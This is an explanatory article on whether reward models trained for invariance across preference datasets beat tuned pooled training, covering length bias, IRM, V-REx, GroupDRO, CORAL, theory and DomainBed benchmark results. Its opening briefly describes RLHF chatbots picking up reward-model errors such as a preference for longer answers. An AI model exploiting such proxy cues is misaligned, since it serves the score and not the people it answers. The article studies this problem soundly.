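# Do reward models trained for invariance across preference datasets beat well-tuned pooled training?

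## What is an invariant reward model, and what is it compared with?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges. During training, it scores a chatbot's answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise the scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the algorithm raises the score rather than human approval itself, systematic errors in the reward model tend to affect the chatbot's answers.

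Most reward models learn from several preference datasets mixed together. An invariant reward model learns from the same mixture, but its training also uses labels showing which dataset each example came from, and favours cues that predict preference in the same way in every dataset. These cues are meant to keep working on data from new sources. The comparison is with pooled training, which uses the same mixture without the dataset labels. Pooled training is a stronger baseline than it looks. In image classification, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that it matched the specialised methods when carefully tuned.

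### Learning a score from pairs of answers

The raw material is a set of triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The developer usually starts from a language model that already follows instructions and, in the standard recipe set out by Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, adds a linear layer on top that turns the model's internal state into a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to labels. It sets the probability that one answer beats another at $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss,

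$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the score gap $\Delta$ is zero. With a gap of 2, it is 0.13 if the preferred response scores higher and 2.13 if it scores lower, so confident mistakes add the most to the total loss.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt changes both scores equally and cancels out, so pairs can identify differences in reward but never its absolute level, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025). The background of a photograph can predict its label by itself, but the topic of a prompt cannot predict which answer is preferred, because both answers share it. A misleading cue has to be something in which the two answers differ, though the topic may change how much that difference counts.

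Reward models are usually compared by preference accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, so two models with equal accuracy can have quite different losses.

### Why sources differ, and how length gets in

A source is one preference dataset, with its own prompts, answer-writing models, annotators and instructions. Sources can differ greatly, as do the three used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open questions, labelled by people. Stack consists of technical questions from StackExchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. The paper uses 100,000 pairs from it. For RLCD's 40,000 pairs, a language model wrote the answers under contrasting prompts, some of which asked for unhelpful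 output, and the labels come from the prompts instead of a judge. Answers average 169 tokens (word pieces) in WebGPT, 236 in Stack and 45 in RLCD.

More recent collections differ as much. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open datasets of preference pairs in *When Data is the Algorithm*. Mathematics makes up 29% of one (ORPO) and 17% of another (TuluDPO), while a third (Code-Preference-Pairs) contains only programming. In HelpSteer, 35% of prompts were rated average or worse for quality. They also scored the pairs with an independent reward model, which agreed with the recorded preference for only 70–80% of pairs in four of the datasets, and more often in the programming one. Some of that disagreement must be the reward model's own error, but the datasets evidently differ in how noisy they are. Datasets also differ in how useful they are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) benchmarks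 popular ones individually, and on an average of seven scores a preference mix made for the OLMo 2 language model reaches 69.4, against 44.8 for the harmlessness and red-teaming part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

Annotators also differ. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and prefer answers dense with jargon. Lay users would often choose the answer with less jargon. When sources disagree about which answer in the same pair is better, the difference is a labelling shift, and reading the answers more carefully won't remove it.

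A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the preference label in some sources but not reliably in new ones. Answer length is the standard example. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer was the preferred one 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer is less than three words longer on average, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

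These regularities are weak, but reward models learn them strongly. In the same 2023 experiments, run on 7-billion-parameter Llama models, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, whose preference accuracy was only 61.5%. Tracking individual pairs over training suggested that the models learn length first because it is easy to learn. They learned little from most pairs, whose score gaps stayed near zero. They became confident on only a few pairs, mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred, and their confident errors were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

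Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length cue by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation with length, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and accuracy still dropped by seven points. These figures are from 2023, but the problem persists. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in comparisons of clinical answers, the winners were systematically longer but not better on the criteria that matter for safety.

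Part of the length signal, however, is probably legitimate, because people often want detail and some prompts ask for it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) includes this caveat about its own debiasing method. A method that removes the whole length signal may do worse on a new source where longer answers really are better.

### Pooled training

An environment is a group of training data, and an invariance method looks for relationships that are stable across environments. Here an environment is usually one source, but data can be grouped in other ways. For example, *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats source datasets, prompt styles and target groups as environments when looking for directions in a language model's activations that represent concepts such as toxicity. $R_e(r)$ denotes the average Bradley-Terry loss of reward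 model $r$ on environment $e$.

Pooled training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimises the average loss over all sources together:

$$\min_r \sum_e \alpha_e R_e(r).$$

The mixture weight $\alpha_e$ is the share of the training loss given to source $e$. If the developer concatenates the files without choosing weights, each weight is proportional to the size of its dataset, and Stack would account for 63% of the loss in a pool of the three sources above.

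Pooled training fits the average length preference of its sources, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a reward model sees only which answer is longer and gives that answer a bonus $b$. If the longer answer wins in a share $p$ of pairs, the loss is lowest at $b=\log(p/(1-p))$. The best bonus is 0.23 on WebGPT, 0.39 on Stack and 0.54 on RLCD. With equal weights, pooled training gives a bonus of 0.38, which is right for the average of the three sources but not necessarily for a fourth.

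### Four invariance methods on pairwise data

**IRMv1.** Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to look for a representation of the data on which one and the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they replaced it with a penalty, known as IRMv1:

$$\min_r \sum_e \Big[ R_e(r) + \lambda \big( \nabla_{w|w=1} R_e(w \cdot r) \big)^2 \Big].$$

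Here $w$ is a dummy multiplier, fixed at 1, that scales all the scores. On preference pairs the gradient is $-\mathbb{E}_e[\Delta\,\sigma(-\Delta)]$, which is zero exactly when rescaling the scores would not lower the loss on source $e$. Their example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the green background. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, grass deserves a different weight in each, and that variation shows that it is an unreliable cue. The right weight for length likewise varies across the three preference sources. In the toy model the penalty is zero in all of them only at $b=0$, so a large enough $\lambda$ removes the length bonus. At the pooled solution the summed penalty is about 0.0004, while the bonus lowers the summed loss by 0.054, so $\lambda$ has to exceed roughly 130 before the penalty outweighs the reduction in loss. An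 experimenter who tried only small values would see no effect.

**V-REx.** The proposal in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) is to penalise the variance of the source losses:

$$\min_r \sum_e R_e(r) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(r),\dots,R_m(r)\big).$$

A model that leans on an unstable cue does well where the cue is strong and badly where it is weak, so its losses spread out. In the toy model the pooled bonus gives losses of 0.690, 0.675 and 0.661, and they become equal only when the bonus disappears. To equalise losses the method may have to make the model worse on its easiest source, which its inventors regard as a price worth paying. They also concede a weakness: the penalty cannot distinguish a source the model has failed to learn from one whose labels are simply noisy. That matters for preference data, where the programming pairs look cleaner than the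 rest and V-REx could spoil good predictions on them to match noise elsewhere. (Its gradient also amounts to a reweighting of the sources.)

**GroupDRO.** Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied training against the worst group, here the worst source:

$$\min_r \max_e R_e(r).$$

GroupDRO keeps a running weight for each source, increases it multiplicatively when that source's loss is high, renormalises the weights, and scales the next training step by the weight. If the new source resembles any mixture of the old ones, the worst-case loss limits how high its loss can be. However, GroupDRO does not necessarily remove unstable cues. In the toy model, the worst source is WebGPT, and GroupDRO sets the bonus to WebGPT's own optimum of 0.23, so length counts for less but still counts. Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally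 that, under regularity conditions, a solution of this kind is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the source losses. GroupDRO is thus the least "invariant" of the four methods. It also needs strong regularisation, which limits how closely the model fits its training data. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on photographs of faces, networks that fitted every training example reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group with or without GroupDRO. Under a much stronger penalty on the network's weights, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and pooled training 37.8%.

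**Feature alignment.** The remaining family works on the model's internal features $\phi$ and tries to make their distribution the same in every source. The adversarial version descends from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Carried over to preference pairs, it trains a second classifier $c$ to guess the source from the features, while the features change so as to defeat it:

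$$\min_{\phi,h} \max_{c} \; \sum_e R_e(h \circ \phi) - \lambda\, L_{\text{source}}(c \circ \phi),$$

where $h$ turns features into a score and $L_{\text{source}}$ is the classifier's error. A "gradient reversal" layer does this in ordinary training by flipping the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the features. *Deep CORAL* (2016) does without the opponent and penalises the distance between feature covariance matrices,

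$$\frac{1}{4k^2}\,\lVert C_e - C_{e'} \rVert_F^2,$$

for $k$ features, which with more than two sources one can sum over pairs of them. If the features carry no trace of the source, the reasoning goes, the scorer cannot use source-specific habits. But the alignment term never looks at the preference labels. If length differences had the same distribution in every source, alignment would leave the length cue alone, however much its meaning varied. It may also erase what the model needs. Programming pairs and chat pairs ought to look different, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the best degree of conciseness depends on the task. Arjovsky and colleagues raise the same objection: the distribution of a genuinely causal feature can change between environments, and then matching it enforces the wrong invariance.

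Some RLHF work on invariance falls outside this comparison. Zheng and colleagues apply a V-REx-style variance penalty to the chatbot's own training, over groups that their algorithm infers, and leave the reward model unchanged. Their results therefore concern invariant policies rather than invariant reward models.

### An unseen source is not a source without labels

Both alignment methods were first developed for domain adaptation, where the learner trains on labelled data from the old domain and unlabelled data from the test domain. Domain generalization, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz define it, allows no data from the test domain, labelled or unlabelled. For a reward model, adaptation would mean training with the new source's prompts and answer pairs before anyone has judged them. This is often realistic, since judging is the expensive part. But it is also an easier task, because training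 can draw on the length and topics of the new answers, so a gain under adaptation is not evidence of a gain on an unforeseen source.

### What makes a comparison fair

An invariance method earns its extra machinery only if it beats pooled training under three controls.

The test data should come from a source entirely excluded from training. The leave-one-dataset-out test involves training on all sources but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each source. If the test pairs are drawn at random from the training sources, length predicts preferences as well in the test as in training, so the test can't be used to distinguish spurious cues from sound ones.

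All methods need the same tuning budget (the number of hyperparameter settings and training runs each may try) and the same kind of rule, fixed in advance, for selecting the final model. Otherwise, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn, readers may credit the algorithm with a difference that came from the tuning. The worst case is oracle selection, which picks the final model using labelled data from the test source that no real user would have. Invariance methods are especially prone to this problem because they add a hyperparameter, $\lambda$ or $\beta$, that pooled training lacks. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), which aims to improve on IRMv1, acknowledges that methods built on that penalty often fail to beat a well-tuned pooled baseline.

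The comparison must also tune the mixture weights for pooled training. Otherwise, a gain from reweighting the sources will be mistaken for a gain from invariance. Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of reweighting on classification tasks, with groups defined by labels and known cues rather than by dataset. On bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with pooled training, 88.0% with upweighting of rare groups and 91.4% with GroupDRO, so reweighting accounted for most of the improvement. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, upweighting scored slightly below pooled training (64.8% against 66.4%), while GroupDRO reached 77.7%.

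## When should invariance beat pooling in theory?

An invariance method discards a cue that works in the training sources to protect against a source where the cue fails. A small example shows when this is worthwhile.

### Two cues and two sources

Suppose a reward model's only inputs are which answer in each pair scores higher on an imperfect measure of quality and which is longer. Annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer in 75% of pairs in every source. They prefer the longer answer in 90% of pairs in source A and 80% in source B. Among pairs with the same label, the two inputs are independent.

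With A and B in equal shares, the longer answer wins in 85% of the pooled pairs. Because of the independence, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each cue earns its own bonus, worked out as in the earlier one-cue model: $\log(0.75/0.25)=1.10$ for the better answer and $\log(0.85/0.15)=1.73$ for the longer one. When the cues conflict, the longer answer comes out ahead, so the pooled model always ranks the longer answer first. On the training pool this is the right policy, since the longer answer wins 65% of the conflicts. (New mixture weights would not change the ranking, because length is the stronger cue in both sources.)

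The pooled model's accuracy on a new source therefore equals the share of that source's pairs in which the longer answer wins. A rule that ignores length scores 75% on every source, so invariance beats pooling only if the longer answer wins in fewer than 75% of the new source's pairs.

| Source | Longer answer preferred | Pooled model | Invariant rule | Best rule for that source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
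| A (training) | 90% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| B (training) | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| New, weak length cue | 55% | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| New, reversed length cue | 10% | 10% | 75% | 90% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a model built for that source alone. Where length reverses, such a model prefers the shorter answer.

Invariance needs a somewhat larger shift to beat pooling on Bradley-Terry loss than on accuracy. If the longer answer wins a share $t$ of the new pairs, the pooled model's average loss is about $1.52-1.37t$ and the invariant rule's is 0.56, so the two are equal near $t=0.70$. The pooled model still gives quality its bonus, which makes its score gaps more informative than its rankings. When $t$ is between 0.70 and 0.75, the invariant rule is more accurate but has the higher loss.

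The example favours invariance because it makes length a stronger cue than quality. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues measured, the longer answer won only 56–63% of the time. With those rates, the length bonus in the example falls to 0.38, too little to outweigh the 1.10 for quality. The pooled model then ranks by quality whenever the cues conflict, so removing the length bonus changes no rankings. Both models are 75% accurate, though their losses differ. Invariance can raise accuracy only if the unstable cues together outweigh the stable one. Three independent cues as weak as length could be just enough, if all of them favoured the worse answer. The 2023 experiments suggest that a real reward model may also rely on length more than the loss warrants.

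Arjovsky and colleagues compared pooled training with IRM on images of handwritten digits. They labelled each digit by whether it was below five, flipped 25% of the labels, and coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test, and a network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% on the test. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to two binary cues and confirmed that the pooled predictor is wrong 90% of the time once colour reverses. They also point out that IRM's settings in the original experiment were chosen with the help of the test set. This oracle selection makes the 66.9% optimistic.

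Few data sources completely reverse a spurious cue. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shifts to clinical data and found that invariance methods and related methods improved significantly on pooled training only when the spurious correlation was extreme. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained without the spurious cue.

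Label noise also affects whether invariance beats pooling. If quality completely determined the label, a pooled model with enough data would gain nothing from using length. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that when people label items by looking at the input, and several people judge each item to reduce noise, the rule connecting input to label is often stable across environments and pooled training has a good chance of succeeding. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that uniform label noise hurts pooled training when spurious cues are present, while some invariance methods resist it. Preference data look closer to the noisy case, judging by the label disagreement that Djuhera and colleagues found.

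### How many sources does the method need?

The example has one unstable cue and two sources that expose it. Real answers differ in many more ways, and an invariance method has to use a handful of sources to identify which of those differences are unstable cues.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how the number of environments limits IRM. In their model, each example has a label $y$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and two groups of features:

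$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The stable features $z_c$ relate to the label $y$ in the same way in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ also predict $y$, but their means and variance change between environments. The learner observes $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, which mixes the two groups of features but in principle allows both to be recovered. The learner also has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, so small samples cannot explain a failure. Preference pairs fit this model if the features are differences between two answers and $y$ records which answer won.

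When $f$ is linear and $E>d_e$, then under mild conditions an exact solution of the IRM problem uses only stable features and works in every environment. If instead $E\le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some predictor that relies on environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on IRM's objective. A similar earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues required more environments and gave no guarantee about the solution IRM finds.

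The failure comes from combinations of unstable cues. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 2 units on length and 1 on formatting in source A, and by 1 on length and 2 on formatting in source B, with equal variances. The leads sum to 3 in both sources, so "length plus formatting" looks like a stable cue although neither part is stable. A third source in which both leads are 1 would reveal the instability, because the sum there is 2. Each new source can rule out one more such combination. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy the constraint, and can be more accurate than the invariant predictor in every training environment where those features are predictive enough.

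By this count, five preference datasets would be enough for at most four independent unstable cues. Nobody knows how many such cues preference data contains, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental features than environments. They extend their results to later alternatives to IRM, including V-REx.

Other methods may need fewer sources. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove that in a variant of the same model both IRM and pooled training fail unless the number of environments grows in proportion to the number of spurious dimensions. Their own algorithm, which repeatedly matches feature distributions across environments, needs environments to grow only with the logarithm of that number. This result favours feature-alignment methods in theory, but it depends on the data model, and Arjovsky and colleagues' objection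 to feature matching still applies.

Language models are non-linear, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear models is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that uses only the stable features in a region near the training data, but elsewhere uses all the features with the weights pooled training would have chosen. Almost all training examples fall inside that region, so the predictor's behavior outside it barely affects IRM's penalty. For one choice of the region's size, the share of training examples outside it is at most $e^{-d_e/8}$, where $d_e$ is the number of environmental features. With 100 environmental features, that is fewer than four in a million, too few for any realistic preference dataset to reveal the difference.

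This predictor agrees with pooled training on nearly every example from a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means and their mirror images. The required distance grows with $\sqrt{d_e}$, which is also roughly the typical distance between randomly drawn environments, so a new source need not be unusual to be far enough away. If the environmental cues reverse strongly enough in the new environment, the error rate can exceed 97%. If the new source resembles the training sources, pooled training already does reasonably well. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over pooling in this setting.

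However, the theorem only proves that a nearly optimal solution can still depend on unstable cues. It doesn't show that gradient descent on a pretrained language model would find that solution rather than a simpler one that ignores length everywhere. So IRM has no general guarantee of success, but only experiments on text can show whether it fails on a particular set of sources.

### What a penalty does at a given strength

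Even when the invariant rule exists and the sources suffice to identify it, the practical penalty, IRMv1, may not find it. Kamath and colleagues found a case close to the two-cue example. Suppose quality agrees with the label in 90% of pairs, and length agrees in 80% of pairs in one source and 75% in the other. Quality is now the stronger cue, and full IRM would keep it and drop length. But IRMv1 with a very large penalty relies on length more than pooled training does. On a source where length agrees in only 10% of pairs, the squared-error losses are 0.18 for the ideal invariant predictor, 0.28 for pooled training and 0.38 for IRMv1 in the large-penalty limit.

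This happens because IRMv1 penalises only a wrong overall scale of the scores, and some predictors that use length have the right scale in every source. Adding sources does not help if length agrees with the label in over 72% of pairs in every source. Kamath and colleagues find a similar failure with the logistic loss, which is the same function as the Bradley-Terry loss, when quality agrees with the label in 95% of cases and length agrees in 90% in one source and 80% in the other. In the squared-error case, all the predictors rank the answers identically and differ only in confidence, so preference accuracy would not reveal the failure.

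Sampling error causes a separate problem. In another of their examples, the stable cue's agreement rate is 75% in all three environments, and the strict form of the IRMv1 condition recovers the invariant predictor. When they changed the rates to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% and made equally small changes to the other cue, the only solution was to score everything zero. A finite penalty is less sensitive to such small differences, but its strength has to suit the sample size.

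Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain why the penalties respond so differently to strength. They study a simple model in which the weight $\beta$ on a cue is the product of two trained parameters. When training has settled, the weight is

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\left\{0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\omega(\omega+\lambda_2 s)}\right\}}{m+\lambda_4 s},$$

where $a$ measures how well the cue predicts the label, $s$ how much its behaviour varies between environments, $\omega$ is the weight decay (a standard penalty on large parameters), and $m$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss. A penalty that acts through $\lambda_2$ reduces the numerator, and at some finite strength the cue disappears. One that acts through $\lambda_4$ only enlarges the denominator, so the weight shrinks without ever reaching zero.

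A version of CORAL that aligns both means and covariances makes the cue disappear, while covariance-only CORAL and V-REx shrink it. IRM's effect can be non-monotonic, with sudden drops at high strength. GroupDRO suppresses a shortcut at first but may then leave a constant remainder, as in the earlier one-cue model. Domain-adversarial training is unstable and varies with the random seed. Wang and colleagues confirmed these patterns in small simulated models and in networks trained on digit images, both much simpler than a reward model with billions of parameters.

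Under their formula, a cue disappears at $\lambda_2=(a^2/\omega-\omega)/s$. In the two-cue example, $a$ is 0.7 for length and 0.5 for quality, so with a weight decay of 0.1, and treating each cue separately, the thresholds are $4.8/s$ for length and $2.4/s$ for quality. Quality, the stable cue, outlasts length only if it varies less than half as much between sources. In the idealised example quality doesn't vary at all, so no penalty of this kind removes it. In real data it will vary somewhat, if only through sampling error. Wang and colleagues saw stable features degrade earlier with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192. A useful penalty strength has to fall between the two thresholds, and the developer knows neither in advance.

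### When annotators disagree

The cases so far assume that there is one stable rule worth finding. Preference sources may have no such rule, because their annotators want different things. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case, the labelling shift, by comparing the lowest error rates that three kinds of predictor could reach with unlimited data.

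Let $X$ be the input, $D$ the source, and $M$ some partial information about the source, such as a description of its annotators. $R_{\text{pool}}$ is the lowest average error of any predictor that uses $X$ alone, $R_{\text{DI}}$ the lowest for one that also uses $M$ ("DI" for domain-informed), and $R_{\text{full}}$ the lowest for one that knows the source exactly. Then

$$R_{\text{pool}} \ \ge\ R_{\text{DI}} \ \ge\ R_{\text{full}}.$$

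Extra information can always be ignored, so it cannot raise the lowest achievable error.

An invariant reward model, like a pooled one, scores an answer from the prompt and the answer alone, so its average error over new sources from the same population as the training sources cannot fall below $R_{\text{pool}}$. With enough sources, data and capacity, pooled training approaches that limit, provided that a single score can represent the average preference. Invariance can still beat pooling when there are too few training sources to represent the population, or when the new source is unlike the population. With only a handful of preference datasets to train on, the first case is a real possibility. Invariance can also win when the criterion is error on the worst source rather than average error.

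Zhu and colleagues then bound the value of knowing $M$. Let $f_{\text{pool}}$ and $f_{\text{DI}}$ be the best predictors without and with it, and let the margin $\gamma(X,M)$ be the gap between the probabilities of the most likely label and the runner-up. Their first theorem states:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{DI}}\}\big] \ \le\ R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}} \ \le\ \Pr(f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{DI}}).$$

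Source information helps most when it often changes the prediction and the annotators in question are nearly unanimous. With only two possible labels, as in a preference pair, the left-hand side is the exact gain.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's contrast between medical experts and lay readers. Half the sources have expert annotators and half have lay ones. In 20% of pairs, one answer is dense with jargon and the other is plain. Experts choose the jargon and lay readers choose the plain answer, each 90% of the time. On all other pairs, both groups choose the same answer 90% of the time. Pooled training gets half of the contested pairs right, for 82% accuracy overall. An invariance method would discard jargon as an unstable cue, predict at chance on the contested pairs, and also get 82%. A model that is given the annotator's group gets 90%.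 The theorem gives the same eight-point difference, because knowing the group changes the prediction on 10% of pairs and the margin on those pairs is 0.8.

A second theorem guarantees a gain of at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$ when every margin is at least $\gamma$ and two independent draws of $M$ lead to conflicting predictions with probability at least $\epsilon$. Here that minimum is four points, half the true gain. The share of the possible gain that a model realises also depends on how well $M$ identifies the source, and Zhu and colleagues prove matching bounds for the remaining gap, $R_{\text{DI}}-R_{\text{full}}$.

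If one rule is best in every source, all three error rates are equal, and ignoring the source does not increase error. Zhu and colleagues suggest this explains why pooled training does well on image benchmarks, where a dog has the same label in a photograph or a sketch. In that case, source information can help only a model too limited to learn the common rule. On a benchmark of four image styles, adding a description of the style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small pretrained vision model and from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one from the same family.

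The condition also counts against invariance. If pooled training can learn a rule that is already best everywhere, an invariance method can add nothing except perhaps efficiency with limited data. In the two-cue example, the condition fails exactly where invariance wins, because the best rule is to follow length in A and B but quality in a source where length agrees in 55% of pairs. The same kind of shift also limits how well the invariant rule can do. Where length reverses, its 75% is 15 points below what a model given the source could reach.

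Agreement rates can differ between sources even when annotators share the same preferences. Length may predict preference better in one source because its annotators like long answers, or because its longer answers happen to be better. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes both possibilities in versions of the coloured-digit task. In some versions, the probability of a label for a given image changes between environments. In another, selective sampling ties colour to the label while that probability stays fixed. A pooled model with enough data and capacity could learn the common rule when the probability is fixed, but when it changes, no amount of data would make the environments consistent.

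Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on two language tasks. In the first, people rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale. The training set had 59,235 sentences and 1,481 annotators, with four or five ratings per sentence, and about 40% of the labels conflicted. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict each individual's rating. Pooled training reached 49.1% accuracy. The methods that used annotator identity only during training did no better, with 48.1% for IRM, 48.4% for CORAL and 49.1% for GroupDRO. Ordinary training reached 90.5% when the input also contained the annotator's demographic profile.

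That jump is surprisingly large, given that an earlier method designed for annotator disagreement reached 64.6% with the same model. The profile's twelve fields, which range from age and income to politics, are enough to single out many individuals. If some annotators appear in both training and test data, the model may be recognising people rather than learning how groups differ. Whether or not that explains the jump, the three invariance methods failed to improve on pooling, as the theory predicts. The gain from the profile also depends on how the model uses it. With a frozen language model and a linear classifier on top, adding the profile raised accuracy only from 45.9% to 46.4%, whereas with a small neural network on top it rose from 55.1% to 78.5%. A linear classifier can learn that some people give higher ratings, but not that they read particular sentences differently.

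The second task used entirely separate sources for training and testing, and the gain was much smaller. The model predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews, training on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and testing on reviews by 1,334 others. The source information was 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and for the reviewer at the tenth percentile from 55.1% to 56.4%. The reported uncertainty on the pooled average was 1.1 points, so the improvement in average accuracy is barely distinguishable from noise.

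The equivalent for a reward model would be to supply the annotators' instructions, or a description of the annotators, alongside the prompt. The developer would need that information for the new source as well as the old ones. Both of Zhu and colleagues' language tasks involve labelling single texts, so their paper does not test whether the approach carries over to pairs of answers.

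## What did fair comparisons find in image classification?

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for generalising to new kinds of images. Their experiments used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing the final model, so it was hard to tell how much of a reported gain came from the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare the best-known methods under the same conditions. Although their results are for image classifiers from 2020 rather than reward models, they are the main reason to ask for proof that an invariance method beats pooled training.

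### The design of DomainBed

DomainBed contains seven datasets, each divided into several domains, the usual word for environments in image research. Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST contain artificially altered handwritten digits. Each domain in Rotated MNIST has its own rotation angle, and Colored MNIST is the coloured-digit task of Arjovsky and colleagues. The other five datasets contain real images. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the domains differ in image style. PACS, for example, has paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. In Terra Incognita, the domains are the locations of cameras that photograph wild animals. VLCS is the closest analogue to a pool of preference datasets, because each of its four domains is a photo collection that a different team assembled.

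The first release compared pooled training with eight other methods, including IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL and domain-adversarial training, but not V-REx. For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out the test domain and trained 20 networks, each with randomly drawn hyperparameters. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so that the error bars would include chance variation in the search. In all, they trained 45,900 networks.

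For the real images, they also used every method to fine-tune ResNet-50, a larger pretrained network than most earlier work had used, and they randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images.

### Three ways to choose the final model

Twenty trials produce twenty models, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without such a rule, and they tested three.

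*Training-domain validation* sets aside a fifth of each training domain, pools those examples, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This method is sound if the new domain resembles the training domains.

*Leave-one-domain-out validation* holds out one training domain at a time, trains on the others with the same settings, and tests on the held-out one. It then picks the settings with the best average score and retrains the final model on all the training domains. This makes sense if the old and new domains are like random draws from one population. With five preference datasets, a full leave-one-dataset-out test needs 15 different training mixtures under this rule, compared with 5 under training-domain validation, each run with every hyperparameter setting.

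*Oracle selection* chooses a model using labelled data from the test domain. DomainBed used that data only once per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmarking method, but it shows whether any of the twenty models was good.

### Pooled training held its own

The table gives accuracy on unseen domains, averaged over the seven datasets.

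| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

Under each rule, no method beat pooled training by more than one point. The choice of rule mattered more than the choice between pooled training and CORAL.

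Some losses on individual datasets were much larger than the averages suggest. On DomainNet, with training-domain validation, pooled training reached 41.2%, IRM 35.7% and GroupDRO 33.7%. The gains over pooled training were smaller. On VLCS, domain-adversarial training scored 78.7% against 77.4% for pooled training, and its lead grew to 2.3 points with oracle selection. This is mildly encouraging for preference data, given how VLCS was assembled. But with eight competing methods and seven datasets, at least one method was likely to beat pooled training on some dataset by chance.

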